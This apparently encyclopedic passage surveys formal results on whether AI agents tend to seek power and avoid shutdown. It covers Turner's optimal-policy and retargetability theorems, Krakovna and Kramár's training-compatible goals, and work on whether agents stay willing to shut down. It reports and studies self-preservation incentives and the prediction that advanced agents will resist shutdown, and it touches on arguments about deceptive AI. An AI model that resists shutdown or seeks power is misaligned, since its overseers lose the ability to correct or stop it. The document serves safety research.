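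How an agent affects others depends on its goals for them. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a game-playing agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became adversarial, while agents that maximised it were helpful. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) builds on this idea, proposing that AI systems raise an aggregate measure of human power instead of pursuing a goal of their own. It suggests that this objective might be safer than maximising utility directly.

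### Goals over states, observations and actions

All the MDP results above assume that rewards attach to states and that the agent adds them up over time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists this as one of the main limits of the theorems, because a claim about a wide range of goals shouldn't depend on goals having this form. For example, no such reward function can express the goal of visiting Kitchen exactly once unless the state records whether the agent has been there.

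In August 2021, Turner compared three kinds of goal: goals over states, goals over the whole history of the agent's observations, and goals over the history of both its observations and its actions.

A small tree shows how they differ. A robot first presses Stop or Go, then twice presses either a left or a right button. After Go, each press lights the lamp on that side and turns off the other, and the last lamp lit stays on forever. After Stop, the robot still presses the buttons, but both lamps stay off. Suppose the robot is completely patient and every distinguishable result has an independent random value from the same continuous distribution.

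| What the goal attaches to | Results after Stop | Results after Go | Probability that Go is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The history of observations | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The history of actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, pressing left twice in the dark counts as a different result from pressing right twice. The robot has as many ways to get a high value after Stop as after Go, so the tendency to avoid Stop disappears. The pairing argument leads to the same conclusion without probabilities, because swapping each history after Stop with one after Go turns every goal that favours one button into a goal that favours the other. Turner wrote that optimal behaviour for goals of this kind would tend to look like random twitching.

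The gap between the first two rows widens quickly in longer episodes. In one of Turner's examples, an agent watches an image of four black or white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it dies and its later actions have no effect, so only one history of observations is possible. If it flips the second pixel instead, 4⁴⁹ histories are possible, which is more than 10²⁹. If all histories have different values, the fatal move is best in fewer than one in 10²⁹ reassignments of those values. If rewards are instead attached to states and the agent maximises its average reward, only the final image matters. A surviving agent has sixteen possible final images and a dead one has one, so survival is best in 16/17 of the reassignments.

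Whether a goal is "over states" depends partly on how one describes the environment. If every state included a log of all the buttons the robot had pressed, goals over states would be as fine-grained as goals over actions, and the first row of the table would have the same result as the last. The last row also assumes that the robot keeps choosing after Stop. If Stop ended its activity, there would be one history after Stop and four after Go, and Go would again be optimal with probability 4/5. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow later derived a similar bias towards choices that leave more choices for later.

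These differences matter for Omohundro's argument, which starts from the premise that capable agents have coherent preferences. Turner's second post that month, *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, covers preferences that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and so can be represented by a utility function. It shows that most such preference orderings favour seeking power in the settings that the theorems cover, so coherence is some evidence about what an agent will do. But coherence alone doesn't imply a drive to survive, because an agent can also have coherent preferences about its own button presses. Any sequence of actions is optimal for a goal that gives a value of 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other.

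One reply is that hardly anyone would build an agent with arbitrary preferences about its own movements. A factory owner wants finished products and doesn't care which motor commands produce them. A comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* argues that instrumental convergence follows from caring about what will happen in the future. The comment applies this even to language models that Anthropic trains on a written constitution. It argues that the training makes them prefer to be helpful and honest now and also to remain so later, and that the second preference is enough for instrumental convergence.

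The comment makes an exception for agents with other concerns, not about the future, that override this one. Some designs rely on such concerns. For example, an approval-directed agent picks whichever action its overseer would approve of, so its goal is about the action itself. Most realistic goals are probably about both actions and the future, and the balance can matter a great deal. Suppose the robot's values for Off and the two final lamps are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but it also values the act of pressing Stop at 0.2. The probability that Go is optimal then falls from 0.67 to 0.47. If it values pressing Stop at 0.5, the probability falls to 0.21.

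## From optimal policies to retargetable decision procedures, 2022

The 2021 theorems assume an agent that always finds the best policy for its goal, which few real agents can do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, also co-authored the 2021 paper.

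The pairing argument uses optimality only to show that swapping certain rewards redirects the agent from one option to another. The argument also works for an agent that chooses badly if it responds to the swap in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli made this response the central assumption and called it retargetability.

### Three outcomes and six utility functions

The main example is a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings. Either a ghost kills the player at once, or the player escapes and ends up with a cherry or an apple. The agent assigns a utility to each ending and picks the ending with the highest utility. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and together these assignments form one orbit.

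| Death | Cherry | Apple | Ending chosen | How the utility function arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Starting point |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Swap death and cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Swap death and apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | New starting point |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Swap death and cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Swap death and apple |

Each of the two utility functions that favour death has two variants that favour survival, and all four variants are different. Four of the six utility functions therefore favour survival.

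### Retargetability and the counting proof

In the general theory, a decision procedure f takes a parameter θ and gives the probability f(A | θ) that the agent ends up in a set of outcomes A. The parameter can be a utility function, the reward function for a training run, or any other setting whose entries one can rearrange. θ favours A over another set B if f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ).

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, whenever θ favours A, φθ favours B. By Proposition 3.4, every orbit then contains at least as many parameters that favour B as favour A. This is because φ maps the parameters that favour A one-to-one to parameters in the same orbit that favour B.

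Here φ doesn't have to be an involution, because this definition assumes that the swap reverses the agent's preference. The 2021 proofs needed an involution to show that.

A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The resulting parameters all belong to Θ, the set of parameters under consideration.
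3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 states that every orbit of an n-fold retargetable procedure satisfies

the number of parameters that favour B ≥ n × the number of parameters that favour A.

To prove it, suppose that k members of an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k different members that favour B, which makes n batches of k. By the third condition, no parameter appears in two batches, so at least nk members of the orbit favour B. In the Pac-Man example, k and n are both 2, which gives the four utility functions that favour survival.

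The third condition is necessary. Consider a contrived procedure that chooses death when the utilities of death, cherry and apple are (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) or (5, 0, 10), and chooses survival for the other three orderings of these values. Whenever it chooses death, swapping death's utility with either fruit's makes it choose survival. But both swaps lead to the same three utility functions, so the procedure chooses survival as often as death instead of twice as often.

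The second condition matters whenever designers would consider only some parameters. If they would never give the cherry a higher utility than death, only three of the six utility functions remain, and two of them favour death. Most of the swaps that would have redirected the agent to survival now lead to utility functions that nobody would use.

The theorem's inequality excludes parameters that favour neither side. If they are included, at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in every orbit favour B or neither side. For n = 1, this is one half, the same fraction that the 2021 theorems guaranteed.

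A larger majority doesn't make the comparisons transitive. Suppose an orbit has three settings, and a procedure chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 at the first; 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 at the second; and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 at the third. Then X is more likely than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X, each at two of the three settings, so the comparisons form a cycle. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* therefore proves only a limited form of transitivity.

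### Which procedures qualify

An appendix to the paper applies the theorem to several ways of choosing that fall short of maximising utility or even minimise it. The table shows the results of applying seven of them, and one that the theorem doesn't cover, to the three endings. Each middle column gives the chance that the player dies when death has one of the three utilities, and covers two of the six utility functions.

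| Procedure | Death has 10 | Death has 5 | Death has 0 | Favour survival | Favour death | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimise utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Best of two random draws | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Quantilise, top half | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
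| Pick an ending at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Boltzmann choice gives each ending a probability proportional to e^(utility/T), where the temperature T is 1 here. A quantiliser picks at random from the best available options, here the top half. A satisficer picks at random from the options that are good enough.

The satisficer favours survival less often than the others. When death has utility 10 or 5, death and one of the fruits both pass the threshold, so the player dies half the time. The paper describes survival as strictly more likely for two-thirds of the utility functions under satisficing too, but its figures show this for only two of the six. Theorem 3.6 still holds, since death is never more likely than survival.

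In each row except the last, the chance of death averages 1/3 over the six utility functions. This must hold for any procedure that always picks one of the endings based only on their utilities, because each ending has each utility equally often over the whole orbit. The tendency to survive therefore comes from the symmetry among the endings. Better or worse optimisation changes which utility functions lead to death, but not the average chance of it.

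Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this result for every procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. If B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that create the copies leave the whole set of available options unchanged, then at least n times as many utility functions favour B as favour A. The proof uses the facts that relabelling the options and their utilities together doesn't affect the chance of choosing any of them, and that a set of options is at least as likely to contain the chosen one as any of its subsets.

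B must contain copies of A, not just more options than A. Suppose the player can no longer pick a fruit directly. If he escapes, he can choose between a path that leads to the cherry 70 per cent of the time and the apple otherwise, and a path with these chances reversed. Let the utilities of the cherry, the apple and death be 10, 9 and 0 in some order. A maximiser chooses death if it has utility 10, and also if it has utility 9, because the better path then has an expected utility of only 7. Death is therefore optimal for four of the six utility functions, even though survival offers two options and death only one.

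The theorem also does not always cover procedures that treat some outcomes specially. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilisers assumes a uniform starting distribution over the options. They conjecture that it extends to other starting distributions, as long as every option in B is at least as likely under that distribution as every option in A. Without that condition, the result can fail. If the starting distribution gives death 80 per cent and each fruit 10 per cent, a quantiliser that samples from the top half dies with probability 1, 0.8 or 0.6, depending on whether death has the highest, middle or lowest utility. Death is therefore more likely than getting a fruit for all six utility functions.

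The word "retargetable" is somewhat misleading, because the definition doesn't require that anyone can steer the procedure. Picking an ending at random ignores the parameter, but it qualifies because no parameter makes it favour death, so there is nothing to redirect. A procedure that always chose the cherry would qualify for the same reason. The procedure that always chooses death, which the paper calls "stubborn", fails because changing the parameter never changes its choice.

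The parameter doesn't have to represent a goal either. In another of the paper's examples, the agent receives a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves it, so the procedure is five-fold retargetable.

The paper also covers a simple learner. A bandit algorithm tries actions repeatedly and estimates their rewards from the results. This one has five actions with fixed rewards and 100 trials. On each trial it usually repeats the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε it explores another. At the end it settles on the action with the highest estimate. It finds the best action with probability at least

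1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰,

which is 0.92 for ε = 0.1. Swapping the reward of the best action with that of any other action therefore changes what the algorithm learns to do. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it is four-fold retargetable from any one action to the other four. Their proof treats the best action as almost certain to be found, so it relies on enough exploration. With ε = 0.01 the formula guarantees only 0.22.

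### From half of each orbit to three-quarters

Theorem 3.6 shows that, for agents that maximise average reward, more usable swaps guarantee a stronger tendency, which the 2021 paper had left open. If one set of long-run behaviours contains n copies of another, and the other conditions of the 2021 theorem on end points hold, then in every orbit the larger set is optimal over the smaller for at least n times as many members as the reverse.

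The result is simplest for states where an agent can choose to stay. Suppose Shutdown is one such state and the agent can reach n others with certainty. Swapping Shutdown with each of them gives n copies, so avoiding Shutdown is average-optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit.

In the environment that starts at Fork, the agent can stay in Left, Right or Porch instead of Shutdown. So n = 3, and the guarantee is three-quarters, up from half under the 2021 corollary. Turner and Tadepalli also derive three-quarters for the 2021 paper's environment, on which this environment is based. Under uniform IID rewards, the exact probability of avoiding Shutdown is 0.765, slightly above the guarantee because the agent can also alternate between Left and Alcove.

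| Environment | Other states where the agent can stay | Guarantee in 2021 | Guarantee in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at Start | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Left-right environment | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Russell and Norvig's grid | 10 | 1/2 | 10/11 |

The guarantee for the robot is exact whenever all the rewards are different, as in the 80 of 120 assignments that favoured Corridor. The 2019 preprint had already given the fraction 10/11 for the grid, but only for IID rewards, and the same fraction now applies to every orbit.

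In his thesis, which includes this work as a chapter, Turner summarised the bound as showing that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. More precisely, the guaranteed minimum proportion increases. The paper suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, but the bound could guarantee this only if there were about a million suitable alternatives to dying immediately.

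Only whole copies count, so the guarantee can understate the larger set's advantage. With two shutdown states and three others, the three contain only one full copy of the two, and the guarantee is still one half. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the true ratio in such cases is three to two, which would raise the guarantee to three-fifths.

### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

To test the idea in a larger setting, Turner and Tadepalli analysed Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Their analysis concerns whether the player will have left the first room after 1,000 steps. It is purely theoretical and involved no trained agents.

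The analysis begins with reward functions that can assign any number to each possible observation, or screen, at step 1,000. It divides the observations into those that require the player to have left the first room and those that don't. Far more observations require leaving, because there are many more combinations of rooms, scores and items outside the first room.

Let n be the number of observations that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. One can then match each observation that doesn't require leaving with n different ones that do, and swap their rewards. An agent that picks the best final observation is therefore n-fold retargetable from staying to leaving. If 1,000 observations didn't require leaving and a million did, the guarantee would cover 1,000/1,001 of every orbit. The paper argues that the actual ratio is very large but doesn't calculate it.

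Some observations are possible either way, since the player can leave the room, come back and wait. The analysis counts these as staying, so it can only underestimate how often the player leaves. The conclusion also depends on having enough steps. If the episode ended before the player could reach the door, every possible final observation would be from inside the room.

Choosing a final observation at random would also usually take the player out of the room. This procedure is already very competent, because it selects a destination and then follows a policy that reaches it. A player who pressed buttons at random would probably die before getting far.

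People don't usually write reward functions that give each screen its own number, so the paper also covers rewards that depend only on the items in the player's inventory at the end. Keys, swords, torches and amulets each have a weight, and the reward is the total weight of the items held. If the player stays in the first room, he can end up with one key or with nothing. Elsewhere he can end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with that of each other item gives three copies, so with positive weights at least three-quarters of every orbit favours leaving.

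The guarantee has fallen from a fraction close to 1 to three-quarters, because four weights allow far fewer variants than a separate number for every screen. Three-quarters also understates how often a perfect maximiser would leave. With positive weights, a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone, and the player can collect both, so a perfect maximiser would always leave. The swap matters more for imperfect learners, which might settle for the single most valuable item they have found.

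For learners, the result depends on how well they explore. Earlier researchers had reported that the basic version of the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm known for learning many Atari games from the screen, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli inferred that it never picks up even the first key. The player needs that key to leave the room, and the other items are in other rooms. DQN therefore receives zero reward throughout training however the designer sets the reward weights, so changing them can't affect what it learns or get it to leave the room.

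A better learner can explore three more rooms and find the sword. If it stays in the first room for the key, the key must have the higher weight, and swapping the weights of the key and the sword makes it leave to get the sword. This argument assumes that the learner knows how to reach the sword and responds to the weights sensibly. It also excludes the case where all the weights are zero. No permutation changes a list of zeros, so if a learner stays in the first room in that case, permuting the weights can't make it leave.

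The authors expected, but did not prove, that Go-Explore, an algorithm that had recently solved the game, would be even more retargetable because it remembers the places it has found and returns to them. They also speculated that more impressive learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, since people value an algorithm they can train for many tasks. For example, almost any learner can learn to stay put when the reward is 1 at the starting position and 0 elsewhere, but moving that reward to the end of the game redirects only a learner that is good enough to finish the game.

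Turner and Tadepalli extended this speculation from games to the real world. They thought the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 accepted shutdown only because they couldn't learn behaviour as complicated as resisting it. They predicted that sufficiently advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. This prediction also assumes that different rewards give a trained agent different internal goals. They labelled that assumption as speculation too.

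An algorithm can be flexible enough to be useful without meeting the conditions of Theorem 3.6. For example, a company may be able to train a robot to clean any room in a building. The theorem requires swaps that turn every reward function that favours an outcome without extra power into one that favours an outcome with it. The second condition also requires the new reward functions to be ones that the company might use. If the company would only train the robot to clean, and no cleaning task requires it to resist shutdown, the swaps produce reward functions outside Θ.

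Value iteration is a standard method that approaches the optimal policy through repeated calculation. The authors conjectured, but did not prove, that under mild conditions a procedure of this kind shows the same tendencies as the optimal policy when stopped after a long but finite time. They also did not see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent can only partly observe.

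### Counting actions and counting outcomes

At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose he will die unless he first climbs down the ladder. For every setting that makes a procedure choose "down" first, there may be four swaps that make it choose another action. Counting first actions therefore suggests that agents tend to die, but nearly all the final outcomes lie beyond the ladder, so counting those suggests that agents tend to survive. Turner and Tadepalli warn readers not to confuse the two counts.

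Both counts are correct, but they apply to different procedures. Suppose that the four fatal actions all lead to the same final screen, that climbing down leads to a choice among nine others, and that the rewards are all different.

| Procedure | What the rewards attach to | Share of cases in which the player dies |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first action with the highest reward | The five first actions | 4/5 |
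| Choose a first action at random | Nothing | 4/5 |
| Reach the final screen with the highest reward | The ten final screens | 1/10 |
| Reach a final screen chosen at random | Nothing | 1/10 |

A planner whose reward depends on the final screen chooses a fatal action only if the screen that shows its death has the highest reward. Otherwise it climbs down, since that is the only way to reach any of the nine other screens. Rearranging the rewards among those nine can change which screen the planner reaches, but not its first action.

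Whether to count actions or outcomes therefore depends on how the procedure responds to changes in its parameter. Outcomes are the right things to count if the agent changes its route when a designer swaps the values of two outcomes, so that it reaches the newly favoured one, whereas actions are the right things to count if the parameter directly affects the agent's next move. An observer can't tell which to count from the environment's structure alone, because both kinds of agent can operate in the same environment.

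How often a learner dies also depends on its ability. Suppose it has learned to reach the fatal screen and m of the nine others, that its discoveries don't depend on the rewards, and that it goes to the best screen it knows. It then dies in 1/(m + 1) of cases, which is every case if m = 0, half if m = 1, and a tenth if m = 9. As the learner improves, its death rate falls from 1 towards the perfect planner's rate.

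As with the robot's Off state, the count also depends on how finely the rewards distinguish outcomes. The planner would die in 4/13 of the cases if the four fatal actions led to four different screens, and in half of them if the reward could depend only on whether the player was alive.

Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying but less useful in practice. That it is less useful is a reason to expect people to build systems whose behaviour follows outcomes. For any particular trained system, though, one would still have to find out which changes to its training reward would redirect its behaviour, and Theorem 3.6 takes the answer as given.

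## Agents that learn their goals in training

The theorems start from a reward function that assigns a number to every state. A training algorithm receives rewards only for the states the agent visits, and uses them to adjust the parameters of a neural network. Changing the reward of a state the agent never visits may change the optimal policy, but it has no effect on what the agent learns, as with DQN in Montezuma's Revenge.

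A trained network can therefore differ from the optimal policy in two ways. It may be bad at getting reward, which the 2022 results on retargetable procedures partly cover. It may also be good at something other than getting reward, or contain nothing worth calling a goal. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal to learned policies for future work, and in 2022 Turner concluded that he had misunderstood what that step involved.

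### What reward does to a network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. This contradicts the common expectation that a very capable agent trained this way will try to get as much reward as possible.

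His argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that it repeats actions that went well. In the simplest of them, each action changes the network as follows:

change in parameters = step size × reward that followed × direction that makes the action more likely

More recent methods such as PPO replace the reward with an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. Either way, the reward sets the size of the adjustment, and nothing in the formula copies the reward function into the network as a goal.

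Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The computations running just before each press are mostly about trash, so training strengthens those. Later the robot learns that the button exists and what it does. Turner saw no reason why the robot would then try to press the button, because training had never strengthened a habit of acting to get the button pressed.

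One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care about it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

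Another objection is that some algorithms, such as value iteration, provably converge on the optimal policy. Turner replied that such guarantees require conditions that real agents don't meet. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and an agent that never presses the button doesn't learn how rewarding it is.

Turner relied on instrumental convergence in the essay when he argued that a robot that cares about trash would avoid pressing the button, since pressing it might make the robot stop caring about trash. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values. So an agent that doesn't care about reward may still seek power for the sake of what it does care about. But Turner rejected the assumption that we can infer what an agent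 cares about from the designer's reward function.

Turner said he was not certain of this account and that some people do seem to value reward for its own sake. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. One critic had complained that such essays treat these methods as the whole field and leave out systems like AlphaZero, which plans ahead. The theorems about optimal policies are a better approximation for a system that searches explicitly for high-reward outcomes.

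### Turner's later view of the theorems

In a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that they used "reward function" loosely when they implied that it describes a trained agent's goals. Turner also added disclaimers about this to the 2021 paper.

After NeurIPS accepted the second paper in 2022, Turner wrote that the first had made the mistake "super strongly" and the second less so. He still found the theory beautiful and thought the second paper had a real chance of applying to realistic agents, but he now considered optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He had also been reluctant to publicise the result because he feared it would encourage worries about utility maximisation that he considered subtly misguided.

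He also had doubts about the work's practical value. In a discussion of his doctoral research, he called the study of power-seeking better than nothing but found it hard to imagine that it would solve alignment. Another safety researcher disagreed, replying that others might use the formalism to design systems without power-seeking incentives, and that a formal conference paper was more persuasive to machine-learning researchers than Omohundro's essay.

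Turner (2024) was much harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He wrote that the idea of agents maximising reward had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited the 2021 and 2022 papers as evidence.

His main target was a different argument, which holds that training will probably produce an AI that deceives its developers because more deceptive goals than honest ones are consistent with good behaviour in training. The essay tests this kind of reasoning on a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of them give wrong answers on other pairs, so someone reasoning from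 the count would expect the network to fail on new problems, but it generalised to them.

The experiment shows that a trained network need not resemble a typical function that fits its training data, but it doesn't show which goals training favours. Turner thought a better argument would have to estimate how many settings of a network's parameters produce each kind of behaviour, which nobody knows how to do for future systems.

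In these remarks Turner objects to using the theorems to predict what training will produce, but he does not retract any of the proofs. He still worried about people deliberately building AI agents and giving them large projects, and he favoured testing for power-seeking and responding firmly to any that appeared. By September 2024 he was no longer especially pessimistic about the technical side of alignment.

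### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind tried to extend the theorems to trained agents. They assumed only that an agent acquires some goal that fits its behaviour in training, which need not be the training reward. For simplicity, they represented this goal as a reward function.

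They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training. This set usually contains many goals besides the intended one. Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals compatible with that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

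The CoinRun result supports two parts of the approach. The agent behaved as if it had a goal other than the intended one, and it pursued that goal competently in levels it had not seen. But the experiment provides no evidence about survival, and it doesn't test the further assumption that the agent's goal is a random draw from the compatible set.

The theorem concerns an agent in a state, s_new, that it never visited in training. One action there leads with certainty to a terminal shutdown state, which the agent also never visited, and the other actions lead elsewhere. A state is recurrent here if some policy makes the agent certain to keep returning to it.

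Krakovna and Kramár measure how much such a state is worth by its expected discounted number of visits, V, counting a visit on the first step after s_new as 1. If the agent can reach a room on step k and stay there,

V = γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ)

A room counts towards the result if V is greater than 1. A room the agent can enter on the first step counts for any γ above 0. One that takes two steps to reach counts if γ is above 0.5, and one that takes ten steps counts if γ is above about 0.82. At γ = 0.9, every room within 22 steps counts.

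Suppose n recurrent states reachable from s_new meet this condition, all rewards are at least 0, and the agent can't get from s_new back to any state it visited in training. Then in every orbit within the compatible set, goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1. If the agent's goal is equally likely to be any member of the orbit, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1).

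The proof swaps the reward of shutdown with that of a recurrent state. Write r(Off) for the first and r(Room) for the second, and suppose that shutdown is optimal. The agent collects r(Off) once, but it could have collected V × r(Room), so

r(Off) ≥ V × r(Room) > r(Room),

as long as r(Room) is above 0. After the swap, the room is worth V × r(Off), which is more than r(Room), the new reward for shutting down. Shutdown is therefore no longer optimal. All the rewards involved belong to states that the agent never visited, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one did. Each of the n rooms gives a different goal, because each swap puts the highest reward in a different room. Retargetability does the rest.

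The argument also works if r(Room) is 0, provided that r(Off) is not. The exception is a goal that gives 0 to shutdown and to everything the agent can reach, since no swap can change the agent's behaviour.

### A robot in a new building

An invented example shows what training determines about an agent's goal and what it leaves open. A robot trains in an old building, where it starts in Hall and can move to Desk or Shelf and stay there. It learns to go to Desk. This behavior is compatible with any goal that gives Desk a higher reward than Shelf. In this example, Desk has a reward of 8 and Shelf has a reward of 2.

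The robot's owner then puts it on the Landing of a new building. From there it can move to Off, which ends the episode, or to Workshop or Garden, where it can stay. Training did not determine the rewards of these three states. In this example, they are 100, 5 and 1 in some order, the reward for Landing is 0, and γ = 0.9. Moving to Off gives a discounted return of 0.9 times Off's reward. Moving to Workshop or Garden and staying there gives 0.9/0.1 = 9 times that state's reward.

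| Off | Workshop | Garden | Value of Off | Value of better room | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 90 | 45 | Off |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 90 | 45 | Off |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 4.5 | 900 | Workshop |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 900 | Workshop |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 4.5 | 900 | Garden |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 0.9 | 900 | Garden |

All six goals fit the robot's training equally well, and four of them make it avoid shutdown. Four out of six is exactly the guaranteed share for n = 2. If the three rewards were 9, 3 and 1, the robot would avoid shutdown in all six cases, because receiving 9 once is worth less than receiving 3 at every step.

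Suppose the old building had a door from Hall to Workshop that the robot never tried. If Workshop had a reward of 100, going to Desk would not have been optimal in training, so two of the six goals no longer fit the robot's behaviour. Two of the remaining four favour shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár treat it as obvious that reassigning rewards among unvisited states keeps a goal in the compatible set. This holds only if the agent had no untried route from its training states to the states whose rewards are swapped.

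Training could also include shutdown. Suppose the robot had learned to choose Off over Desk in the old building. Desk gives 8 at every step, so choosing Off is optimal only if its reward is at least 80. Only the first two goals in the table still fit, and both make the robot shut down on the Landing. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the shutdown state is new, so its prediction applies to an agent whose training did not constrain the reward for shutdown at all.

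### How much depends on the assumptions

In the earlier theorems, an agent in a terminal state keeps collecting that state's reward forever. In the proof by Krakovna and Kramár, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. This is a natural way to model an episode that ends, but combined with the assumption that no reward is negative, it means that running longer can never reduce the total. Part of the incentive to survive comes from these two modeling choices.

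The table below shows their effect on the robot at the Landing, with γ = 0.9 and independent rewards drawn uniformly from the range shown.

| Range of rewards | Shutdown reward collected | Probability that shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Once | 0.003 |
| 0 to 1 | At every later step | 0.33 |
| −1 to 0 | Once | 0.90 |
| −1 to 0 | At every later step | 0.33 |

In the first row, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is more than ten times that of either room. In the third row, every further step lowers the total reward, so stopping is usually optimal. If the reward repeats, the three options are equally likely to be optimal, as they are for the patient robot at Start.

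Whether the robot collects shutdown's reward repeatedly or only once also affects the guarantee. With the extremely wide spacing of rewards discussed earlier, the robot at Start entered Corridor in only 50 of 120 assignments, even at γ = 0.99. Adding a billion to every reward makes them all nonnegative, and the count stays at 50 if shutdown's reward repeats. If the robot instead collects that reward only once, the theorem guarantees that it enters Corridor in at least 80 of the 120 assignments.

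Krakovna and Kramár list their other simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold. The assumption of a random goal is probably the most doubtful. Developers choose training tasks to favour some goals over others, and the addition experiment shows how far a trained network can be from a typical solution. But the prediction doesn't require an exactly uniform draw. In the robot's case, it only requires that training not strongly favour goals that give Off the highest reward.

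Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes the 2023 result as "analytic, not experimental" and notes that it still assumes the agent acquires some goal. Clark considers it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. Clark's own argument, like Omohundro's, rests on the point that an agent stopped early is less likely to achieve its goal, and it doesn't depend on counting goals. It applies only to an agent that regards its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people. It gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and Clark concedes that this isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

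### Whether willingness to shut down lasts

If an agent goes to its shutdown state in tests, its developers would want to know whether it will still do so after deployment, in slightly different surroundings. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, proved two results about this, one for near-optimal agents and one for agents with a fixed policy.

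Both results use a set of "safe" states, such as being switched off, that the agent can't leave. In the first result, an environment is (N, ε)-safe if every policy that comes within ε of the best possible value from every state reaches a safe state in N steps or fewer on average. Because the definition covers all such policies, developers need to know the reward function their agent is close to maximising, but not which of these policies it has learned.

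The theorem also needs a measure of how similar two environments are. Gunter and colleagues use a bisimulation metric, under which two states are close if each action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are close to each other. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other. The number of states can differ, so splitting the robot's Off state into two that behave identically wouldn't change the environment's distance from any other.

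For every (N, ε)-safe environment, the theorem guarantees a distance δ such that any environment closer than δ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that none of the new environment's unsafe states is within √δ of a safe one. Near-optimal agents in the new environment take at most one more step on average to shut down, but they have to be closer to optimal for the guarantee to apply.

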